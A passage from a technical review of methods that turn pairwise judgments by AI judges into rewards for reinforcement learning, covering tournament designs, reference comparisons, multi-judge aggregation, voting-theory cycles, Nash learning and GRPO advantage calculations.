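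Agrawal and colleagues tested BlitzRank on 14 benchmarks with 100 documents per query. With ten documents per call, it used about 42,000 tokens per query and scored 56.9 on a standard measure of ranking quality, averaged over two models. A pairwise method scored 57.0 but used 324,000 tokens. The basic versions of three other methods that put many documents into each call used 54,000 to 69,000 tokens and scored 56.0 to 56.7.

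BlitzRank needed 13.6 calls on average, which cover at most 612 of the 4,950 pairs. Placing the top ten requires 945 relations, 45 within the top ten and 900 with the other documents, so BlitzRank inferred at least a third of them. The high scores suggest that inference did little harm. But the pairwise method must also have relied on transitivity, since 324,000 tokens would allow only about 65 per pair. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much accuracy a full set of comparisons would add.

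When a program infers some preferences from others, one wrong judgment can decide many pairs that nobody checked. Suppose seven responses are already in the correct order, and the program has to insert an eighth that is better than all of them. It first compares the new response with the one in fourth place, and the judge wrongly prefers the fourth-place response. The program infers that the top three also beat the new response, so it skips those comparisons. The new response then beats the ones in sixth and fifth place and ends up fifth of eight. The one mistake has put four pairs in the wrong order, and the judge never saw three of them.

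If the judge had compared all the pairs, the same mistake would have left the new response with six wins instead of seven, tied for first place. It would also have created cycles, a sign that something is wrong. With the insertion method, the judge never makes the comparisons that could produce a cycle.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that future methods could weight judgments by how many pairs depend on them. A simpler precaution would be to repeat the judgments that the most pairs depend on.

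### Comparing with fixed reference responses

RRC, the method that locks in the best-supported judgments first, also has a version that compares sampled responses with reference responses rather than with each other. Wang and colleagues have a fixed model write a set of references for each prompt before training. The judge compares each new response with every reference, and the reward is proportional to the number of references the response beats.

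Comparing each of m responses with each of r references takes m × r comparisons. This is fewer than comparing all pairs of responses only if r is below (m − 1)/2, which allows at most three references for eight responses and seven for sixteen. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues used eight references for eight responses, which took 64 comparisons per prompt instead of the 28 needed to compare all pairs.

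More references give a finer ranking. If the judge is consistent, two responses receive different rewards only when at least one reference falls between them in quality. Suppose the references and the responses come from the same distribution. The chance that none of r references separates two given responses is then

$$P(\text{equal rewards}) = \frac{2}{r+2}$$

One reference therefore separates a third of the pairs, 8 separate 80%, 16 separate 89% and 256 separate 99%. Training results follow a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues found substantial gains with 8 or 16 references and smaller additional gains with more, but performance levelled off or fell slightly at 256. The formula accounts for the levelling-off but not the fall. Wang and colleagues suspect performance fell because such a large set contains many similar references, though a small dip could also be chance.

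They also argue that fixed references make training more stable than references written by the model being trained. As that model improved, its references would become harder to beat, and the reward for an unchanged response would fall. With GRPO, much of this effect would cancel out, because a change that affects the whole group equally doesn't affect the advantage. With fixed references, however, a group provides no training signal if the model improves so much that all its responses beat every reference, because the rewards are then all equal.

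The reference design needed more comparisons than the all-pairs design but took less time to train, 10.6 hours against 13.2. This is possibly because the judge can compare a response with the references as soon as the model finishes writing it, without waiting for the rest of the group. Asking the judge about each pair eight times instead of once added only 1.2 hours, because eight copies of the judge ran in parallel while training continued. The number of calls is therefore a poor guide to training time, although each call still uses computing power.

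### Elimination rounds

A knockout tournament of eight responses takes seven comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one response. This design suits finding one good answer. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, use it to choose among eight answers to a maths or chess problem, with several AI judges voting on each match. Redrawing the bracket at random changed the results little. Guan and Du explain that most problems had several correct answers among the eight, so an unlucky draw for one did not matter.

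Training needs an order for the whole group, and a knockout reveals little about the responses below the winner. In a group of eight, half the responses lose their first match. With a random draw and a judge that is always right, the second-best response meets the best in the first round one time in seven and goes out without a win, just like the worst response. If the judge is right 80% of the time, even the best response wins all three of its matches only 51% of the time. A single knockout also cannot produce a cycle, so it gives no sign that the judge is inconsistent.

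Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, address the unlucky draws by seeding. The model writes one of the eight responses by always choosing its most likely next word. The judge compares this response with the other seven, and the scores give a provisional ranking. The bracket then pairs the top response with the bottom one, the second with the seventh, and so on, so that good responses tend to meet late. Responses that lose in the same round are ranked by their average scores.

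They used this design and four others to train a model to plan trips. The table gives the share of test cases in which AI judges preferred the model's plan to one from a strong commercial model, not counting ties. Before reinforcement learning, this share was 16.4%.

| Design for eight responses | Comparisons | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| One reference response | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
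| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Single elimination, seeded | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

A Swiss system plays a fixed number of rounds, here three, and matches responses with the same record so far. In double elimination, a response drops out after two losses. Seeding and double elimination used the same number of comparisons, and the model trained with seeding did better. However, the test had only 250 queries, so each win rate has a chance error of about three points, more than any gap between neighbouring rows. The results support the view that a seeded knockout can perform nearly as well as comparing all pairs, with half the comparisons, but they are weaker evidence on which of the designs with fewer comparisons is best.

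### How fewer calls could score higher

Another remedy for unlucky draws is to repeat the knockout. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) redraw the bracket at random each time and add up each response's wins. They trained a model to write research reports, with eight responses per prompt, and tested it after one and two passes through the training data.

| Design | Judge calls per prompt | Training hours | Score after one pass | Score after two passes |
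|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 88.59 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.65 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.91 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.77 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.05 | 46.33 | 55.04 |

After one pass, the model trained with three knockouts scored 6.03 points higher than the one trained with all pairs. Its training also used a quarter fewer calls and took 23.5% less time. The higher score is surprising because fewer judgments from the same judge should not give a more accurate ranking.

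One possible explanation is that knockouts space the rewards differently. If the judge makes no mistakes and the draw is random, the best of eight responses always wins three matches. The second-best wins 1.43 on average, the third 1.00 and the fourth 0.69. If these averages are the rewards, the GRPO advantages of the top four responses are +2.32, +0.61, +0.14 and −0.21. Win rates over all pairs would give +1.53, +1.09, +0.65 and +0.22. Knockouts therefore mostly reinforce the best response. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that knockouts give a sharp signal early in training, when the responses differ greatly in quality.

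ArenaRL partly tests this explanation, because it turns the ranking from every design into evenly spaced rewards. Without the difference in spacing, comparing all pairs did slightly better than the seeded knockout.

Chance is at least as plausible an explanation. A fourth knockout only adds information, yet after one pass the score was six points lower with four knockouts than with three. After two passes, the model trained with three knockouts had fallen 2.76 points behind the one trained with all pairs, while the model trained with four was 4.47 points ahead of it. These swings suggest that two training runs can easily differ by several points by chance.

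The 6.03-point lead also comes from the best of the ten tournament settings that Yang and colleagues tried. The others included eight knockouts and a variant in which the judge picks the best two of four responses. Averaged over all ten settings, the score was 47.1 after one pass and 51.8 after two, both only about one point above the scores from comparing all pairs. The same model judged the responses in training and scored the test, so even a real lead might partly reflect that model's preferences. The evidence suggests repeated knockouts score about as well as comparing all pairs, usually with fewer calls to the judge.

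Here too, training time depends only partly on the number of calls. Running four knockout tournaments takes as many calls as comparing all pairs, but training took 15.5 hours less. Training with a single knockout took 59.65 hours, while scoring the eight responses separately took an average of 11.48 hours with a similar number of calls.

### Matching each new response with a few earlier ones

Each round of a knockout has to wait for the previous one, and comparing all pairs has to wait for the slowest response. In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this delay by starting to judge while the model is still writing. They train on maths and science problems where a program can check the answer, and call the judge only when a group's answers are all right or all wrong, because the program's rewards give no training signal in those cases. The judge then compares the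 written reasoning behind the answers.

As soon as a response is complete, the judge compares it with the earlier responses that have the best, worst and median win rates so far. The second response has only one possible opponent and the third has two, so a group of eight needs at most 1 + 2 + 3 × 5 = 18 comparisons. For n responses the maximum is 3n − 6, so sixteen responses need at most 42 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

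Under this design, raw win rates partly reflect the draw of opponents, as in the earlier example where E faced only the weak response H. Zhou and colleagues therefore fit a Bradley–Terry model by minimising

$$-\sum_{(i,j)} \big[\,o_{ij}\log p_{ij} + (1-o_{ij})\log(1-p_{ij})\,\big] + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \beta_i^2$$

Here βᵢ is the logarithm of response i's strength, and pᵢⱼ is the model's probability that i beats j. The verdict oᵢⱼ is ½ for a tie and γ for a win by i, where ½ < γ ≤ 1. The sum includes each comparison twice, once as (i, j) and once as (j, i). The final term is the penalty on squared log-strengths described above, which keeps the strengths finite.

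The fit cannot fully make up for missing comparisons. Suppose a judge that makes no mistakes compares eight responses, numbered from 1 for the best to 8 for the worst, which finish in the order 4, 6, 2, 8, 3, 1, 7, 5. (When the number of earlier responses is even, the median is the better of the middle two.) The win rates then rank the top four and the worst correctly, but responses 5, 6 and 7 tie at 1/3. Each of them beat only response 8, and the judge never compared them with each other. The Bradley–Terry fit breaks the tie in favour of response 7, because it lost to stronger opponents than the other two did. But response 7 is the worst of the three, and a loss to a much stronger opponent is weak evidence of how weak the loser is.

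Even so, the training results were as good as with all pairs. The table gives averages over six maths, science and coding benchmarks.

| Reward | Comparisons per judged group | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checking only | 0 | 46.3 |
| All pairs, every group | 28 | 51.6 |
| All pairs, only groups with equal rewards | 28 | 53.5 |
| Live matching, only groups with equal rewards | 18 | 53.9 |

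The difference of 0.4 between the last two rows is too small to favour either design. Live matching did better on four of the six benchmarks and worse on the other two. The all-pairs version used win rates as rewards and live matching used the Bradley–Terry fit, so the comparison also does not show how much the fit contributed.

Choosing which groups to judge saved more calls than choosing which pairs to compare. Only 43% to 45% of the groups needed the judge, so comparing all pairs took an average of 12.5 comparisons per group instead of 28. Live matching reduced the average further, to 7.7. But training steps took 25% longer with live matching than with all pairs, possibly because the model in that run wrote longer responses. Both versions were faster than training with answer checking alone, which discards groups with equal rewards and so has to generate about twice as many responses to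 fill each step.

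## Combining the judgments of several people or models

Extra comparisons can also come from different judges. If their biases differ, pooling their judgments can correct some of the consistent errors that don't show up as cycles.

The simplest method is a majority vote on each pair. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. But if a pair is so misleading that each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time.

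A majority arrow is the same for a 2–1 vote as for a 3–0 vote. A weighted arrow keeps the number of votes, which the Bradley–Terry fit, HodgeRank and the Kemeny order can all use. Both kinds of arrow count every judge equally, so the result can be less accurate than the best judge alone. For example, if three judges make independent errors, and one is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right 79% of the time. When errors are independent, the best weight for a judge that is right with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). This gives the good judge a weight of 2.20 and the other two 0.41 each, so the good judge's vote always decides the result. It is difficult to estimate p when nobody has labelled the right answers.

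### Merging graphs with PGED

Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoising (PGED) gives every judge the same weight, then removes cycles from the combined preferences. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* after finding that even GPT-4o often contradicted itself. When GPT-4o judged ten answers to each problem, its preferences contained a cycle for 64% of programming problems and 38% of maths problems.

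The program first adds up the judges' graphs, ignoring ties. If the judges split 2–1 on a pair, the merged graph has an arrow of weight 2 in one direction and one of weight 1 in the other. The program then removes cycles with the same greedy method as TCR, using total weights instead of counts. Finally, it ranks each response by how many others can be reached from it by following the remaining arrows.

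Hu and colleagues prove that this approach finds the true order if there are enough judges. Suppose N judges compare all pairs of n responses, and each judgment is independently right with probability ½ + ε. If the program deletes the smallest possible weight of arrows, then

$$P(\text{true order recovered}) \ge 1 - n(n-1)\,e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2}$$

For ten responses and judges that are right 70% of the time, the bound reaches 95% only with 375 judges. With three judges it is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The greedy method may also delete more weight than necessary, and the theorem assumes that judges err independently, while real judges share some of their errors.

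The experiments are better evidence. Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question in five benchmarks, and Hu and colleagues compared ways of choosing one answer per question. The three small judges each had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B's own answer, without selection | 51.3 |
| Qwen2-72B as the only judge | 53.1 |
| Qwen2-72B as the only judge, cycles removed | 55.0 |
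| Three small judges, majority vote | 53.7 |
| Three small judges, merged graph | 54.9 |
| Three small judges, PGED | 57.0 |

Merging the graphs and removing the cycles each added about two points, and three small judges did better than a single large one. However, more than half of PGED's lead over the large judge used without cycle removal came from one benchmark, HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems.

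Hu and colleagues also used four larger judges to rank 30 language models, making one ranking per question and combining these in five ways. PGED's average rank correlation with a public leaderboard was 0.725, compared with 0.704 for the best single judge with cycle removal. When they turned each judge's graph into a ranking before merging, the correlation fell to 0.673, which they attribute to lost information. The method of combining the per-question rankings had a larger effect than either of these differences, with PGED's correlation ranging from 0.666 to 0.772.

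### Estimating each judge's reliability

A program can also estimate the judges' reliability from the comparisons themselves. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_k (s_i - s_j)}}$$

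Here sᵢ is the logarithm of i's strength, and γₖ measures how strongly judge k responds to differences in strength. In one pool of eight judges, the estimates of γ ranged from 0.05 to 3.5. When two items differ by 1 in s, the most sensitive judge prefers the stronger item 97% of the time and the least sensitive 51%. At the best fit, each item's expected wins again equal its actual wins when each verdict is weighted by its judge's γ.

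An older model, Crowd-BT, assumes that each judge reverses its verdict with a fixed probability, so a poor judge makes mistakes even when one item is much better than the other. Xu and colleagues argue that AI judges differ mainly in how well they detect small differences, which fits the evidence on near-ties.

When ten AI judges compared 20 chatbots, the weighted fit had a rank correlation of 0.996 with a ranking from human votes, against 0.970 for the unweighted fit. With six weak judges and two good ones, the gain was larger, from 0.832 to 0.921. But the reference ranking in that test was the weighted model's own fit to the full data, which favours the weighted method.

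In this model, a judge's sensitivity measures agreement with the fitted ranking, which may be wrong. If two of three judges favour long answers, the fitted ranking can place answers higher for their length, and the third judge can receive a low weight for disagreeing. Xu and colleagues leave such shared biases to future work.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, present a model that allows for systematic disagreement between judges. In their example, judges compare a correct but terse program, a polished program with a fatal bug, and an incomplete program. A coding expert prefers the correct program, while two general judges prefer the polished one. Fitting a single ranking to all the judgments puts the polished program first, and more data only increases the statistical confidence in that result. Their model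 adds terms for how each judge departs from the consensus, which keeps the expert's ranking visible. The consensus still favors the wrong program, so someone has to decide whose ranking to use.

On three public datasets, this model predicted 65–76% of held-out judgments, compared with 58–70% for both the pooled fit and Xu and colleagues' model. But its rankings changed substantially when Yu and colleagues added a biased source that always favoured certain models and supplied about as many comparisons as all the other judges together. The new ranking's correlation with the original was 0.62 on one dataset and at most 0.23 on the other three.

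Both studies used many comparisons to rank a fixed set of language models. A group of eight responses to one prompt has only 28 pairs, so a training program would have to estimate the judges' reliability across many prompts.

### Over-represented groups

The people who give feedback may also not resemble the people who will use the model. Suppose 80% of the annotators come from a group that prefers A to B 60% of the time, and the rest come from a group that prefers A 20% of the time. A then wins 52% of the pooled comparisons. But if users are split equally between the two groups, they prefer A only 40% of the time.

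Some people are easier to reach than others because of their social or online networks. *Graph-Preference Learning* (2026) proposes correcting for this by using the connections between annotators to weight each person's feedback, so that the result reflects a chosen target population. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proposes a correction during data collection, in which developers put each new question to the group whose answer is expected to most improve a measure of social welfare. Both corrections require someone to decide whose preferences should count, and by how much.

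### Majorities that form a cycle

Even reliable and representative judges can produce a cycle. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, the same orders as in the earlier example with three criteria. Two of the three people then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles, now called Condorcet cycles, in 1785. If three people each picked one of the six possible orders at random, their majorities would form a cycle one time in 18.

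None of these people has made a mistake, so the cycle describes how they disagree. Cycle removal would still delete one of the three majorities.

### What a single reward does with disagreement

Most reward models are trained on comparisons from many people, without labels for who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to such data ranks responses by Borda count, their average chance of winning against the alternatives. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any response any score.

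The reason is the same as for win counts in a complete tournament. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that with a penalty of strength λ on squared rewards, the best fit satisfies

$$\text{actual win rate of } x = \text{fitted win rate of } x + \lambda\, r(x)$$

Both terms on the right increase with the reward r(x), so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher reward.

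In the example with three people, every response wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same reward. If 40% of a population share the first person's order and 30% share each of the others, A beats B with 70% of the votes, B beats C with 70%, and C beats A with 60%. The win rates are 0.55 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.45 for C. A model that maximises this reward always answers A, although 60% of people prefer C to A.

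A response that beats every other by majority can also lose under Borda, as X did in the earlier example with five judges. Borda also rewards judges for misreporting their preferences. If three judges rank X, Y, Z and two rank Y, Z, X, Borda puts Y first. But if two of X's three supporters claim to prefer Z to Y, Y drops from seven wins to five, and X comes first with six.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students. Suppose including the information is one unit worse for 80% of users and ten units better for the other 20%. Including it adds 1.2 units per user on average, but 80% of users prefer the response without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons do not always reveal which response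 has the higher average value, so no aggregation rule can fix this in general.

One proposal is to have the reward model output a distribution of scores for each response, so that disagreement remains visible. In a test on data that mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. A model that output a distribution did so on 32%. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution reduced this to 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness stayed the same.

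### When the fit reverses a unanimous preference

Borda never ranks a response below one that everybody likes less, but a reward model can if it has to compute its scores from a limited set of features. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test two axioms on rewards that are a weighted sum of features. Pareto optimality requires the reward to respect every unanimous preference. Pairwise majority consistency applies when the majority preferences between pairs of responses form a ranking, and some choice of weights can produce that ranking. The reward must then produce it too. They prove that a reward fitted by minimising any of the usual convex losses, including Bradley–Terry's, can violate both axioms.

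In the counterexample, two camps rank three very different responses in opposite orders, and each response has a near-copy. Everyone prefers c′, the near-copy of the third response, to the original, c. The large differences on which the camps disagree mostly determine the fitted weights, which happen to rank c slightly above c′.

Ge and colleagues show that using majority arrows satisfies the majority axiom, but any linear rule based on them alone must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference, because it treats a vote of 51 to 49 the same as one of 100 to 0. Their own rule fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that some choice of weights can put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. This rule also satisfies the majority axiom.

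Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded weights. For linear rewards, unanimity holds if the compared pairs differ equally in all directions and by equal amounts. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore suggest choosing comparisons with this condition in mind, although majority consistency can fail even when it is met.

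These theorems show that failures are possible, not that they are common. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) provides some evidence from real judgments that failures do occur. A linear reward designed to respect the axioms violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit, so the ordinary fit must have violated some.

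### Training towards a mix of responses

Another approach does without a ranking. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), the goal is a mix of responses that no rival mix beats on average:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

Here π gives the probability of each response. Game theorists call the solution a Nash equilibrium, and voting theorists call it a maximal lottery. For the population split 40–30–30, the solution is 40% A, 20% B and 40% C. This mix wins against A 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.5 of the time, and the result is the same against B and C.

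Munos and colleagues argue that such a mix reflects diverse preferences better than a single reward does. With three equal groups, the mix gives each response a probability of one third, and a small change in the groups' sizes changes these probabilities only slightly. If the model maximised a single reward, the three responses would be tied when the groups were equal, and a small change would make the model always give the same one. In practice the shift is smaller, because developers usually penalise the model for moving far from where it started. But the mix protects minorities only when the majority preferences form a cycle. In the example with five judges, X beats both rivals by 3 to 2, so the equilibrium is X alone, although two of the five judges rank it last.

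Finding the equilibrium is also harder than maximising a reward. If a model trains only against its current self, it may go round the cycle from A to C to B and back to A. The average of all its past versions can still approach the equilibrium, but storing and running many copies of a large model takes a lot of memory and computation. Munos and colleagues' method, Nash-MD, therefore uses a blend of the current and starting models as the opponent. They prove that the latest version then converges to the equilibrium of a game that penalises distance from the starting model. The proof assumes that the model stores a separate probability for every response, which language models do not do.

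Munos and colleagues tested the approach on summarisation, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. Models trained against six different blends of their current and starting versions beat a model trained on an ordinary reward between 28.4% and 59.8% of the time. A model trained only against its current version won 48.9% of the time, and one trained only against its starting version won 14.8%. Munos and colleagues do not present this as a fair comparison, because the two approaches relied on different models of people's preferences.

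*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) lists several later methods that use the same two-player game. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note that the penalty shifts the solution away from the true equilibrium. They prove that another method converges quickly without the penalty, provided some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. This condition fails if even one response loses to all the others, and a language model can write many bad responses.

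*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) replaces the game with repeated refinement, in which a model is given a response and samples another that people are likely to prefer. This resembles the random walks used for ranking. In the 40–30–30 example, Rank Centrality's random walk would spend 38% of its time at A, 32% at B and 30% at C. Like the equilibrium, it gives all three responses some probability, but it gives more to those with higher win rates.

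### Near-duplicate responses

Win rates also depend on which other responses are in the group. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each response wins half its comparisons. Adding a copy of B that ties with B and has the same results against A and C raises A's win rate to two-thirds and lowers C's to one-third.

| Response | Win rate before | Win rate after | GRPO advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|
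| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | +1.41 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Copy of B | – | 1/2 | 0 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/3 | −1.41 |

The group gave no training signal before the copy was added. Training now makes A more likely and C less likely, even though the copy provides no new information about either. The copy has a similar effect on cycle removal. Removing C's win over A breaks every cycle with one deletion, while any other way takes at least two, so A comes first in the Kemeny order.

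This matters because a model samples some kinds of answer much more often than others. If a group of eight contains six versions of B, one A and one C, A wins 6/7 of its comparisons and C wins 1/7. The win rate then mostly measures how well a response does against the answers the model currently gives most often. Once training has made A common, C wins more of its comparisons, so the model may cycle among the three, as it can when it trains against itself.

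If all the verdicts fit one order, copies change only the spacing of the win rates. With pooled votes, copies can affect the ranking even without a cycle. In the example with five judges, X leads when the judges compare only X and Y. Adding Z puts Y ahead, and each further copy of Z widens the gap because it gives Y five wins and X only three. The Nash equilibrium is more robust to copies. In the cycle with a copy of B, A and C keep a third each, and the two versions of B share the remaining third.

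Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard penalised Bradley–Terry fit is sensitive to near-copies, and they propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others. If B and its copy each count as half an opponent, all four win rates in the table return to 1/2. In a test with AI judges and answers to a single prompt, adding near-copies changed the standard reward much more than the weighted one. The method assumes that similar responses have similar value, but two proofs that differ by one sign can look almost identical even when only one is correct.

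## Rankings as rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses each response's score only relative to the rest of its group, so adding a copy of a response can change the training signal. Converting scores to relative values affects what a model learns from any aggregation rule, because it discards some of the information in the scores and can turn small or accidental differences into large ones.

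### One training step

In TCR, the cycle-removal method of Liu and colleagues, each training step begins with a batch of prompts. The current model writes a group of responses to each prompt, a judge compares every pair in the group, and a program turns the judgments into scores. The GRPO formula converts the scores into advantages, and training moves the model's parameters θ in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat{A}_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid x)$$

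where π_θ(oᵢ | x) is the probability that the model writes response oᵢ to prompt x. Each gradient points towards parameters that make its response more likely, and the advantage sets its weight. GRPO also limits how far one step can move the probabilities and usually penalises the model for drifting away from an earlier version of itself. The updated model then writes new responses, which the judge has to compare afresh.

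Every word in a response gets the same advantage, so if the judge preferred a response for its opening paragraph, training also makes the rest of that response more likely.

### Advantages under each rule

In the four-response example, A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. The rules turn these six judgments into the following advantages.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
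| Win rate, HodgeRank or Bradley–Terry | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Rank Centrality | +1.34 | +0.45 | −1.34 | −0.45 |
| PageRank (d = 0.85) | +0.97 | −0.29 | −1.51 | +0.83 |
| TCR, first tie to A | +1.26 | +0.63 | −0.63 | −1.26 |
| RRC, order A, B, C, D | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

The first row covers three rules because any rule that ties A with B, and ties C with D below them, gives A and B advantages of exactly +1 and C and D advantages of exactly −1, whatever the scores are.

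Only PageRank makes the model more likely to write responses like D. Suppose the model could write only these four responses, each with a probability of 25%, and one training step added a tenth of each response's advantage to the logarithm of its relative probability. D's probability would then rise to 27.0% with PageRank and fall to 22.5% with win rate or 21.9% with TCR. Real steps are much smaller, but their effects accumulate over training.

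These effects add up only if similar judgments recur. If D's win over A was a random slip, the judge will usually prefer responses like A in other groups, and most of the error will average out. The choice of rule matters more if the judge regularly ranks responses like D above those like A but below those like B and C. Training across many groups therefore reduces the effect of random errors, but not of consistent ones.

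### When the scale of the scores matters

In GRPO, multiplying every score in a group by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. For example, Liu and colleagues rescale Elo ratings to run from −1 to 1 before using them as rewards, which makes no difference to the advantages.

The scale of the ranking reward does matter if the program adds a second reward. In RRC, the ranking-based method of Wang and colleagues, a response earns α points for each response ranked below it, with α set to 0.1. If the model reasons before answering, a response also earns 1 point for using the required format. In a group of eight, the ranking is worth at most 0.7 points, so a response in the wrong format always scores below one in the right format. With α set to 10, one place in the ranking would be worth ten times as much as the format.

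Wang and colleagues found that performance was stable for α between 0.05 and 0.5 and gradually declined above 1. They suggest that large values make the normalisation unstable. But the normalisation cancels α when there is no second reward, so the decline more likely happened because the format reward lost its influence.

### Rewarding the best of a bad group

Suppose a judge that makes no mistakes compares four responses with qualities of 90, 80, 70 and 60 out of 100, and then four others with qualities of 13, 12, 11 and 10. With win rates as rewards, both groups get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the two better responses in each group more likely, even though both are poor in the second group.

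This is often harmless, since a model that shifts from worse responses to better ones can keep improving. It does harm when the model should not learn from any of the responses. If all four cite an invented source, for instance, training will reinforce whichever invention the judge found most convincing. A program that checked the sources would give all four a reward of 0, and the group would have no effect on the model.

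### Amplified noise

Rankings can also produce a full-sized training signal when the responses do not differ in quality. If four responses are equally good and the judge picks the winner of each pair at random, the six wins cannot be split equally, because each response would need one and a half. At least one response therefore gets a positive advantage and at least one a negative one. The same is true of any group with an even number of responses and no ties.

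Dividing by the standard deviation then scales the advantages so that their average square is 1. A group judged at random therefore pushes on the model as strongly as a group with clear differences. Without this division, the random group would have less influence. For n responses, the average squared distance of the win counts from their mean is

$$\frac{n-1}{4} \;\text{ for random verdicts}, \qquad \frac{n^2-1}{12} \;\text{ for a consistent ranking}$$

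The first is 3/(n + 1) of the second, which is 60% for groups of four, 33% for eight and 18% for sixteen. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation therefore helps most in large groups. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training runs that leave it out and only subtract the group's mean, though their rewards do not come from pairwise comparisons.

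Another remedy is to leave undecided comparisons out of training. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) splits each group into random pairs and has a judge compare each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts differ, the program drops both responses from the update instead of giving them a reward of zero. This prevents position bias from deciding close pairs, but it can waste many responses, because judges often change their verdict when the order is reversed.

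### What fixed references change

In the version of RRC that counts wins over fixed reference responses, a response's reward depends only on its own comparisons, so adding a copy of another response does not change that reward. The rewards are also always consistent with a single ordering, so there are no cycles to remove.

Fixed references can also show progress, because the average number of references beaten should rise as the model improves. Win rates within a group can't show this because they always average one half. GRPO discards the average number of references beaten when it subtracts the group's mean, but developers can still use it to monitor training.

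References only partly solve the problem of bad groups. If all eight responses lose to every reference, their rewards are equal and the group has no effect on training. But if one of them beats a single reference, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. The best of eight consistently ranked responses gets only +1.53 from win rates. A single mistaken verdict can therefore give a poor response a larger advantage than a good response gets from correctly winning all seven of its comparisons.

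### Training with RRC

Wang and colleagues tested both versions of RRC by training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 7,500 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. The judge was another Llama model, which they had trained on 40,500 labelled comparisons to reason before giving its verdict.

In the main baseline, each response's reward is the probability that the judge prefers it to a single reference response, which the current model writes by always choosing its most likely next word. The table gives results with the 8-billion-parameter judge, for models that reason before answering.

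| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 |
| Model that scores each response | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 |
| Probability of beating one reference | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 |
| Wins within the group, one vote | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 |
| Ranking within the group, eight votes, cycles removed | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 |
| Wins over fixed references, one vote | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 |
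| Wins over fixed references, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 |

In AlpacaEval2 and ArenaHardV2, an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of a version of GPT-4, and the score is the model's win rate. WildBench scores each answer individually.

The largest gain over the probability reward came from fixed references with eight votes, which raised scores from 35.8 to 41.3 on AlpacaEval2 and from 7.8 to 11.2 on ArenaHardV2. Cycle removal therefore did not contribute to this gain. Plain win counts with a single vote per pair already gave 2.9 of the 5.5 points gained on AlpacaEval2. The researchers saw similar gains when they trained a Qwen model.

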